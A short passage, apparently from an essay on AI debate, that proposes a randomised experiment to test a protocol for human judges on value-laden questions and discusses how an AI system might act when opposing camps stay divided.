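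Nobody has tested the combination, and its parts might interfere with each other. For example, a judge who has committed to an answer about the ventilator may defend it out of pride. Researchers could give the same transcripts to two randomly chosen groups of judges, have one follow the protocol and the other only pick a winner, and compare how much the doctor's religion affected each group's results. They could run the same comparison on factual claims with known answers to check whether the extra steps make judges less accurate.

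On some questions, the camps may move in opposite directions even after these changes. Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system that recognises such a disagreement could choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. Waiting is usually safer than acting on a verdict that only one camp accepts, but here it would leave the existing law in force, which is what one of the debaters argued for.
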